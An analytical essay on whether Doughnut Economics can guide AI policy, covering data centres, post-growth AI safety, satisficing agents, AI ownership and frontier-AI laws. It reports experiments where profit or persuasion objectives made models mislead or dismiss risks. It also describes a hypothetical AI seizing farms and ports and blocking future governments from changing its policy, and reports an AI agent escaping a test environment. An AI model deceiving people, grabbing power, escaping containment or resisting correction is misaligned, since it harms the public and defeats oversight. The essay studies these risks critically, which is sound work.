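Local governments often decide whether a data centre gets built. Luccioni and colleagues report that Ireland and the Netherlands have both halted construction in certain regions. Amsterdam first stopped approving new data centres in July 2019 because they were taking up too much land and grid capacity. The city adopted the Doughnut nine months later, so the Doughnut can't explain that decision.

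The model's four-part city portrait would usefully require officials reviewing a data centre's permit application to also ask whether it would delay grid connections for new homes, how much local water it would use, who mined the metals in its chips, and how much carbon dioxide it would cause to be emitted. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly on electricity with the industry's average carbon intensity would emit about 320,000 tonnes a year. At 1.6 tonnes each, that is the annual carbon share of about 200,000 people.

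The Doughnut usually measures a city's carbon footprint by counting only what its residents consume. Most customers of a data centre in Amsterdam would live elsewhere, so approving or refusing it would hardly change the city's footprint. To use the Doughnut for permits, a city would have to count the building's own emissions and compare them with those it would produce at the site the company would otherwise choose.

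## Would AI be safer in an economy that aims at enough?

AI could also be dangerous in itself, for example by deceiving people or escaping their control. AI researchers mostly treat this as the technical problem of making a system do what people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that it is also an economic problem, because an economy devoted to growth will tend to produce AI devoted to growth. They expect AI to be much less dangerous in an economy that aims to give everyone enough within ecological limits.

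The ecologist Salvador Pueyo made an early version of this argument in his 2018 paper *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He imagined AI far more intelligent than people emerging in a lightly regulated market economy, and concluded that such an economy would make the AI more dangerous. He thought business leaders should worry too, since machines could replace them. O'Neill and colleagues found very little later work connecting post-growth economics with AI.

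### Does AI take on its makers' aims?

The argument has three steps:

1. Companies build AI to make profits and grow.
2. AI systems take on those aims.
3. An economy with a different goal would therefore produce safer AI.

Few people dispute that AI companies want to make money and grow, though some of their leaders also care about safety or science. Safety researchers worried about these commercial motives well before post-growth economists took up the subject. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warned that companies may give powerful AI goals that don't serve the public, and that the economy would not fully match human values even if companies paid for all the harm they cause.

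It is less clear that AI takes on those aims. O'Neill and colleagues write that in a growth economy "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". No one literally trains today's models that way. Developers train a language model to predict text, then reward it for completing tasks and giving answers that people or automatic tests judge to be good. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that AI agents built on these models have no explicit objective, unlike the agents in most economic theory.

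An economy's aim could therefore affect AI safety only through companies, which decide what to reward in training, what instructions to give a model and how soon to release it. Researchers have tested the effects of rewards and instructions.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over audiences makes them produce more harmful content. They had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, had simulated audiences choose between pairs of texts, and trained each model on the winning ones. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches 56 per cent of the time, so a company would have a reason to train a model this way.

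The changes were mostly small. The share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in social media posts, which nearly tripled in one model, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, and fell in the other.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how an instruction to maximise profitability affects AI models' judgments of risk. Eight models each reviewed documents from an invented maker of cleaning products many times, with and without the instruction. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign, such as a rise in workplace accidents, and reassurance from a company expert. With the instruction, the share of judgments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74 to 61 per cent.

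In a follow-up with four models, So compared several objectives:

| Objective given to the model | Change in judgments that dismissed the risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Serve all stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit and safety together | +6.4 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

Growth did about as badly as any other objective, which supports O'Neill and colleagues. But the results for the business objectives were too close to tell apart with 360 trials each, and asking the model to serve all stakeholders barely helped. A company that replaced "profit" with kinder words might see little change in how its AI behaves.

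Three of the eight models in So's main experiment hardly reacted to the profit instruction. In a preliminary test, one of the most susceptible models almost stopped reacting when it could reason for longer. Profit-seeking companies built all of these models, so better training can apparently prevent the problem without a new economic system. The study also used only borderline cases, because the models reported obvious dangers whatever their instructions.

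*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) studies eight models whose economic goals conflict with a rule, such as cutting labour costs when there is a minimum wage. How a model treats the rule can depend on whether the pressure to break it comes from a user, someone else or the model's own task.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that commercial rewards and instructions can make AI behave worse, but they provide no evidence that an AI system acquires a lasting desire for growth, which the most alarming version of the argument depends on.

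### Would a different economic goal help?

Nobody has tested whether AI would be safer in a post-growth economy, since no such economy exists. The experiments give some reason to doubt that it would be. El and Zou's models produced more disinformation when they competed for votes, and a post-growth country would still have elections, charities competing for donations and newspapers competing for readers.

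Technical problems would remain too. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* notes that even people with ideal goals would struggle to express them in a way a machine can follow without harmful side effects. A public laboratory that wanted to cure cancer could still reward its AI for the wrong behaviour by mistake.

A better argument for O'Neill and colleagues is that companies would have less reason to hurry. A laboratory that doesn't fear losing customers to a rival can spend another six months testing a model. This argument doesn't depend on AI inheriting anyone's aims, but it does depend on less competition, which slower growth wouldn't necessarily bring. Firms in a stagnant economy could compete fiercely over a fixed amount of business. Strict safety rules are also possible in a growing economy.

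Researchers could easily test one small part of this question. They could repeat the main experiment, at a cost of about $123 by So's estimate, and add an instruction to help meet everyone's needs within ecological limits. They could then see whether models take warnings more seriously with this instruction than with one to maximise growth.

### The AI Doughnut

O'Neill and colleagues also suggest using the Doughnut to judge AI's overall effects. Their example comes from a 2026 paper by O'Neill and Felix Creutzig in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It starts with Fanning and Raworth's world figures for 2022 and shows how AI might change them:

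| | Gets better | Gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Social foundation | Health, education, energy access, connectivity | Employment, equality, social cohesion |
| Ecological ceiling | Land conversion, nutrient pollution | Climate change, water use |

In this scenario, the social improvements come from new technologies, and the social losses occur because the benefits are shared unequally. More precise farming needs less land and fertiliser, while data centres use more water and cause more carbon dioxide emissions.

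The scenario is hypothetical. O'Neill and Creutzig chose the direction of each change to illustrate the method, and they don't say how likely the outcome is. The scenario also includes only one economy, so it can't show whether AI would do less harm in a post-growth economy.

The other ten dimensions stay the same, which isn't always plausible. Extra carbon dioxide would acidify the oceans as well as warm the climate. Political voice doesn't change either, although O'Neill and colleagues list the erosion of democracy among AI's main risks.

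Still, a government that used the diagram could not claim that better health care made up for lost jobs. It would have to look for a way to keep the health care and prevent the job losses.

### Is an AI that aims for "enough" safer?

O'Neill and colleagues blame much of the danger from AI on maximising. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They would replace maximising with satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once. They find such a disaster harder to imagine if an AI's task is to get humanity into the Doughnut than if it is to maximise GDP.

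AI would plausibly be safer in an economy that aims at enough. An AI that pursues ever more GDP always has a reason to take more land, energy and power, while one that aims to feed everyone could stop when everyone is fed. Having several thresholds also helps, because an AI that had to protect both food supplies and political voice couldn't simply sacrifice one for the other.

AI safety researchers have long known that this isn't enough. Suppose an AI has to make sure that everyone in a country has enough food for the next ten years, and considers three plans (the figures are invented):

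| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Give money to poor families and store grain | 95% |
| Do that, and take control of all farms and ports | 99% |
| Do both, and stop any future government from changing the policy | 99.9% |

An AI that isn't trying to produce unlimited food can still try to maximise its chance of reaching the threshold. Such an AI will choose the last plan and might then look for ways to raise that chance to 99.99 per cent.

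An AI that needed only a 95 per cent chance could choose the harmless plan, but it could equally choose either of the others, since all three are good enough. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in 2011. He argued that an AI with a modest target might turn itself into a maximiser, or build one, because:

expected result with a maximiser ≥ expected result with a satisficer

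If a maximiser is easy to build, building one is a simple way for a satisficing AI to reach its target. An AI that has already found an adequate plan has no need to do this, so Armstrong's argument is best read as a warning that satisficing allows dangerous plans, not a claim that it always leads to them.

The Doughnut makes the problem worse in one way, because it has many thresholds. If an AI had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 21 thresholds, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 34 per cent chance of meeting them all. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.8 per cent chance on each, which gives it more reason to choose extreme plans. The world also currently fails most of the thresholds, so an AI with this task couldn't stop for a very long time.

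The thresholds also protect people only from harms that the indicators measure. For example, the share of people without safe water would fall if those people died. Other indicators, such as child mortality, would reflect some of the deaths, but a capable AI might find gaps that the indicators' designers had missed. Training an AI to raise the Doughnut score that Vrizzi and O'Neill proposed would not help either, because the score keeps rising after every threshold is met.

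### More careful ways to satisfice

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, proposed a partial solution called a quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts with actions people might ordinarily take, ranks them by how well they are expected to work, and picks one at random from the best few per cent. A quantilizer would rarely seize the country's ports, because officials hardly ever propose that.

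Taylor proved that if the AI chooses from the best tenth of actions, its expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if it acted as people ordinarily do. For example, if officials would choose a disastrous plan once in 10,000 decisions, the AI would do so at most once in 1,000. If it chose from the best hundredth, the limit would be once in 100, so aiming for better results allows more risk.

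Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster per decision isn't very safe for an AI that makes many of them. After 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63 per cent. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated situations, and that how well they work depends a lot on which actions count as ordinary. What counts as ordinary may be getting harder to settle. A quantilizer was supposed to avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser because people would find that bizarre, but people now hand decisions to AI agents every day.

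*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) offers the closest formal equivalent of the Doughnut. Its AI agent has to keep each of several measures within a target range, and never combines them into one score. For example, a user could ask it to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. Many plans will usually satisfy such a request, so the agent can use other criteria to choose a cautious one, an option the food example lacked. Co-author Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute, which also assesses the planetary boundaries.

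Dima and colleagues prove that their method works, but only in a simplified world with a finite number of situations, where the agent knows the probability of every outcome and never returns to an earlier situation. The method also guarantees only that averages will fall within the target range. An agent with an even chance of buying no fruit or twenty pieces would meet a target of ten on average, but a country that managed its food supply this way would have an even chance of famine.

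This theory applies only loosely to language models, since they have no explicit objective to maximise or satisfice. That weakens both the paperclip story and the proposed solution. How an AI makes decisions is also separate from the goal of the economy around it. A company in a growth economy could build a cautious AI that aims for thresholds, and a post-growth government could build a reckless maximiser by mistake.

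### Who should own AI?

O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profit organisations, or putting AI development under national or international control. One model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together.

They would also govern AI as a global commons, a shared resource whose users agree on rules for it. *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (2026), by Creutzig, Denton, Hine and co-authors including O'Neill, makes a fuller case for this. The idea draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities look after resources such as fisheries and forests. She favoured many overlapping authorities instead of one central government or a free market. For AI, these authorities would regulate data, energy and computing power.

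Treating AI as a commons suits some of its problems, because the whole world shares the risks and no country can manage them alone. But the successful communities Ostrom studied could usually see who was overfishing and punish them. A country could train a dangerous model in secret, and a powerful enough country would be hard to punish.

Changing the legal form of AI companies probably wouldn't be enough, because even a non-profit has to please investors or customers if it needs billions of dollars a year. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but added a profit-making arm in 2019 because it couldn't raise enough in donations to pay for computing. After a restructuring in 2025, the non-profit still formally controlled the company, but OpenAI still competed as hard as its rivals.

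Worker ownership has a similar weakness. O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that cooperatives are more likely than ordinary companies to meet people's real needs. But the staff of an AI laboratory would become very rich if they owned it and it grew quickly. O'Neill and colleagues see a strong case for public or international ownership because AI affects all of humanity, not just companies' employees.

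Public ownership would remove the profit motive but not the rivalry between states. O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who finds it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence and asks readers to imagine Uber improvising the atomic bomb. Governments developed the atomic bomb without seeking profit, and an arms race still followed. But governments later agreed to limit nuclear weapons, and that would have been harder if dozens of private companies had been making them.

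An international laboratory would deal with rivalry more directly if the United States and China both joined. But it would also concentrate enormous power in one institution. If the laboratory made a serious mistake, no independent competitor would know enough to notice.

### Tools instead of agents

O'Neill and colleagues would also favour AI tools, which help a person solve a particular problem, over AI agents, which make decisions and act on their own. They take the idea from the social critic Ivan Illich, who distinguished tools that make people more independent from those that make them dependent. AlphaFold is a good example of an AI tool, since it predicts the shapes of proteins and leaves scientists to decide how to use the predictions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a more general "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it.

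This is probably their most useful proposal for safety, because a system that can't send messages, spend money or run programs has far fewer ways to cause harm. Governments could also require these limits for particular uses, such as running power grids, without changing the whole economy.

The boundary is hard to enforce, though. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Companies would have a strong reason to do this, because an agent can do a whole job without somebody operating it. A country that allowed only tools would have to accept higher costs than its rivals, or persuade them to adopt the same rule.

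The proposal also fits awkwardly with asking an AI to get humanity into the Doughnut, which seems to require a very powerful agent. O'Neill and colleagues partly resolve this in their vision of democratic socialism, where advanced AI would work out policies that meet people's needs sustainably and citizens would choose among them by direct democracy. They suggest that AI could overcome the old objection that no central body could do all the calculations economic planning requires.

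Faster calculation would answer only part of the objection. Friedrich Hayek and other economists argued that planners also lack information, because people often discover what they want only when they have to choose and pay. And if citizens couldn't check the AI's work, whoever trained it could influence their decision by leaving some options out.

### Limits that AI companies propose themselves

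In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on ceilings for how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what AI does.

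They would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The proposal supports part of O'Neill and colleagues' case. OpenAI reported that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". If so, caution does put a company at a disadvantage, and a company that wants to be careful needs its rivals to be careful too.

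But it also suggests that an upper limit on AI doesn't require an end to growth. Altman and Brockman want to limit one dangerous thing, and companies could keep making money within that limit. A growing economy could adopt such a limit, just as it can cap carbon dioxide emissions.

The proposed limit is so far only an idea. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. A leading company might also benefit from a limit that stopped its rivals from catching up. A government could make such a limit binding at home but would need agreements with other governments to extend it abroad.

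The short time available favours limits like this over a new economic system. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and cite an April 2026 forecast that the first general AI system would arrive in 2032. No national government has yet formally adopted the Doughnut. A country that did would still face risks from AI made elsewhere, and might lose its own AI companies to countries with fewer rules.

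### The case for growth and competition

The boldest opponents of O'Neill and colleagues are the effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. O'Neill and colleagues describe it as believing that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise a technological society best, and that human wants are infinite. They object that this puts blind faith in markets, which is a fair reply to the view as they describe it.

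The more moderate case that profit and competition can make AI safer is harder to dismiss. Safety research needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, and profitable companies can pay for both. Customers don't want an AI that lies to them or deletes their files, so companies gain from preventing some kinds of harm. Competition also lets customers leave a careless company and makes it harder for one organisation to control the technology.

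These incentives address only part of the problem. As El and Zou point out, harms such as disinformation usually fall on the public, and customers can't punish a company for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Companies that can afford safety research may still spend too little on it.

Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. That is 0.0075 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by more than about 0.4 points.

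In a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. For anyone who shares that estimate, even a fairly small improvement in safety would justify a year's delay. But they would still need a reason to think a post-growth economy would bring that improvement, and do so better than safety rules in the present economy.

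## What does a plan for advanced AI need that the Doughnut lacks?

Raworth designed the Doughnut to judge whole economies, not to manage a technology. A government's plan for advanced AI has to cover the main dangers, keep up with events, fit what the country has the power to do, and assign duties to particular people. The Doughnut meets some of these requirements fairly well but barely meets others.

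### Dangers outside both rings

None of the twenty-one dimensions tracks whether people could lose control of AI, whether criminals use it to attack others, or how much power a few AI companies hold. The closest dimensions are "political voice" and "peace and justice". Political voice is measured only by the share of people who live under an autocratic government. Peace and justice is measured by the share who think corruption is widespread and the share who live in countries with at least five homicides per 100,000 people.

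The Doughnut's indicators for political voice and perceived corruption would pick up some of the harm, but late. If a ruler used AI surveillance to end free elections, the whole population would eventually count as falling short on political voice. But if an elected government came to depend on one AI company for its defence and public services, that indicator wouldn't change as long as elections continued. Perceived corruption might rise, but only if people knew about the company's influence.

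The homicide indicator is even less sensitive. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In a country of 10 million people with 2 homicides per 100,000, an AI-assisted attack that killed 50 people would raise the rate to 2.5. The country would still be well under the indicator's threshold, so its score wouldn't change.

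Timing is a more basic problem. The social indicators measure how many people already lack something, but a government has to act before a loss of control happens. The ecological ceiling is better in this respect because planetary boundaries mark rising risk. A similar limit for AI would fit the Doughnut's logic but would be very hard to set. Scientists based the carbon dioxide boundary on evidence from past climates, and nobody has experience of AI more capable than people.

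Defenders can reply that the model is open to additions, since Fanning and Raworth write that the social foundation can include anything people need to avoid deprivation, whether material or not, individual or collective. Control over AI would be hard to add under their selection criteria, because it has no official minimum standard and isn't among the UN's development indicators. But a grey wedge, like the one they use for racial inequality, would at least show officials that it is missing.

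The researchers who apply the Doughnut to AI don't rely on it alone. Creutzig and colleagues sort AI's risks into social, planetary and safety domains, and only the first two correspond to rings of the Doughnut. O'Neill and colleagues combine the Doughnut with other remedies, such as a cap on wealth to limit inequality. They also point out that the risks interact, since misinformation from AI can weaken the institutions that supervise AI. If so, protecting democracy plausibly makes AI safer too, but this doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular AI model is safe to release.

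### A further limit for human dignity

Prifti (2023), in *Missing Circles*, tested the Doughnut on four technologies and found a different gap. The model gave a clear enough answer on three of them:

- **Hospital planning.** The University of Chicago's hospitals experimented with AI that predicted which patients would leave soonest, which could help staff free up beds. It associated short stays with postcodes where mostly white, well-off people lived. Giving those patients priority would breach the social foundation.
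- **Bitcoin.** The currency used 0.55 per cent of the world's electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, which threatens the ecological ceiling. (Bitcoin isn't really AI, but the reasoning would be the same for a data centre.)
- **Smart power grids.** They save energy, but poorer households may struggle to afford compatible appliances. A government could use them only if it protected those households.

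The fourth was a social credit system, in which a state collects data about people's daily lives and rewards or penalises them for their behaviour. It could encourage people to recycle and share food, and it needn't deny anyone health care or work, so it could help with both rings while keeping everyone under constant surveillance. Prifti concludes that the Doughnut needs a further limit, on activities that violate human dignity, and pictures it as small circles inside the ring, like chocolate chips.

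Prifti has found a real omission, because the social foundation mostly lists things that people must have and includes little about what nobody may do to them. A government that scores its citizens may deny them a political voice in the ordinary sense, but an elected government could do this without affecting the Doughnut's indicator for political voice.

But dignity is hard to apply as a limit. Prifti prefers a definition from information ethics, under which trees, rivers and even robots have some claim to flourish, though other claims can override it. An official could hardly use that definition to decide whether to install a camera. Privacy would be a narrower limit, and courts already have experience with it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, which deals with much of the problem without defining dignity.

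### Data that arrive three years late

Fanning and Raworth's results for 2022 came out in October 2025, about 33 months after the year ended. With the same delay, results for 2027 would appear in autumn 2030.

AI could change a great deal in that time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They revised their forecasts mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself probably causes most of the speed-up.

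These forecasts are uncertain. Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029, and a forecast that moves so quickly could move back. METR's estimate is also rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that there are many sceptics, though other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. The Doughnut's delay would matter even if the sceptics were right. If AI could do most office work by 2032, for example, the Doughnut wouldn't show the effects until 2035.

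The planned yearly updates should help. Fanning and Raworth submitted their paper in May 2024, so review and publication took about 16 of the 33 months. They could also say that they never meant the Doughnut to be an alarm, and that the goal of ending hunger doesn't go out of date when a new AI model comes out. This defends the goal well, but a government would still need faster figures for a few things. The table is a rough judgment of which indicators could be monthly.

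| Indicator | Could a country measure it monthly? | Would that help it respond to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Young people outside work and education | Yes, roughly, from payroll and school records | Yes |
| Poverty | Roughly, from tax and benefit records | Yes |
| Perceived corruption | Yes, with regular polls | A little |
| Homicide | Yes, from police records | Rarely |
| Autocratic government | No, because it takes time to judge | – |
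| Carbon dioxide in the air | Yes, scientists already measure it daily | No, because one industry changes it too slowly |

Some of the fastest data are therefore not very useful for tracking AI. Monthly figures for data centres' electricity use would be far more informative than daily readings of carbon dioxide in the air.

Faster data also help only if somebody acts on them. A government could decide in advance that income support will expand automatically if payroll employment falls by, say, 3 per cent in six months. Otherwise parliament might spend a year debating how to respond, even if the figures took only a month to collect.

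### What can a country that imports AI decide?

Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build the most capable AI. Most other governments have no say in how these companies train their models or when they release them, but they still have a lot of power over what happens in their own countries.

| Area | What an importing country can decide | What it can't decide alone |
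|---|---|---|
| Tax | How to tax wages, resources and profits made at home | How to tax profits that companies move abroad |
| Welfare | Who gets income, services or a guaranteed job | How quickly AI becomes able to do people's work |
| Procurement | Which AI public bodies buy, and when a person must check its work | What the developer rewarded the AI for in training |
| Energy | Limits on emissions and electricity use at home | The power sources of data centres abroad |
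| Data-centre permits | Whether and where companies may build | Whether they build in another country instead |

The Doughnut is most useful for the decisions in the middle column, because they affect incomes, housing, energy and pollution. It is therefore better suited to a country that imports AI than to one that makes it. But a dangerous system could harm people in both kinds of country, and the importing country has less power to prevent that.

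A country with no AI developers could still set conditions for selling AI to its people by copying New York's approach. New York's law covers any sufficiently large model that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, even partly. To offer such a model there, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that three state laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers operate across the United States.

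A small country has less leverage, since a company could stop selling there. But the country could ask developers for the documents they already prepare for New York, which would take them almost no extra work. Confidential accident reports are harder to get. New York's regulator may share them with other government bodies, but the law doesn't require it to share them with foreign ones.

O'Neill and colleagues would answer that importing countries should have more power over AI. They note that poorer countries supply raw materials and badly paid data work while a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value, and that AGI could make this worse. They propose international control, which no importing country can bring about alone. Meanwhile, the Doughnut's questions about people elsewhere could at least prompt a government to ask its suppliers who labelled their data and on what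 terms.

### Laws that give companies duties

The Doughnut doesn't specify who should do what, or by when. Recent American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, are much more precise. California's governor signed the first of these laws in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
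|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White single out New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's law. New York and Illinois require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

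Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report but may remove trade secrets.

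These laws cover misuse and loss of control, two of the dangers missing from the Doughnut, but they have gaps. They apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so they would not cover a company that built a dangerous model with less computation. In New York and Illinois, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it injures or kills someone, causes more than $1 billion of damage, or involves the model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The escape from a test environment that led OpenAI to pause training in September might not have counted.

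Developers also choose their own risk thresholds. New York can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the law sets no maximum level of risk. The Doughnut, by contrast, sets limits but makes nobody responsible for keeping to them. Neither these laws nor their fines help people who lose their jobs.

A defender could say the comparison is unfair, because Doughnut Economics Action Lab never offered the model as a set of policies. A country could use the Doughnut to state its aims and ordinary laws to pursue them. That is sensible as long as the country passes the laws. Broad aims alone can be hard to enforce, as Wales's experience in court showed.

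The laws could also help fill the gap in the Doughnut. From 2028, New York's regulator must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. A country that collected similar information could publish the number of incidents beside its Doughnut, though a low number might only mean that companies weren't reporting incidents.

### Should a country automate its tax office?

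Prifti acknowledges that the Doughnut is meant for judging a whole economy rather than an individual activity. But governments will face many individual decisions about AI, such as whether to let it run the tax office.

An invented country has 10 million people, 6 million of whom pay tax. Its tax office employs 10,000 people. A foreign company offers AI that could check returns, answer letters and look for fraud, and so replace 6,000 of the office's staff. The government would save £300 million a year in staff costs and pay the company £100 million, a net saving of £200 million.

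The Doughnut would prompt officials to look beyond the money and consider how the 6,000 people will live, whether those without internet access can still file a return, and how much carbon dioxide the system causes, including abroad. They could also compare uses for the £200 million, such as clinics or housing. Spending it all on the former staff would give each about £33,000 a year. O'Neill and colleagues' principle of automating the tasks people dislike would apply to data entry, but perhaps not to helping a worried taxpayer.

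The biggest danger might not appear in the Doughnut's indicators. If the AI wrongly accused 1 per cent of taxpayers of fraud, it would harm 60,000 people, ten times as many as lost their jobs, but no indicator would change unless the demands for money pushed people into poverty. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over it in 2021, but the country remained a democracy with little perceived corruption.

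Other policy tools have to deal with this. Before buying the system, the government could test it on several thousand old cases with known outcomes and compare its mistakes with those of officials. If officials wrongly accuse 2 per cent of taxpayers, the AI would be an improvement. The law would still need to give people a quick appeal to a person who can overrule it, and make somebody responsible for compensation.

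The country would also depend on a foreign supplier to collect its taxes. If those taxes raise £100 billion a year, a one-month failure would delay about £8 billion, 40 times the annual saving, although most of it would probably arrive later. The contract could require a backup system and notice before any withdrawal. Keeping an extra 1,000 trained staff would cost £50 million a year, a quarter of the saving, and would let the office handle the most urgent work by hand. The Doughnut gives officials no reason to pay for that precaution, because nobody is in shortfall until the system fails.
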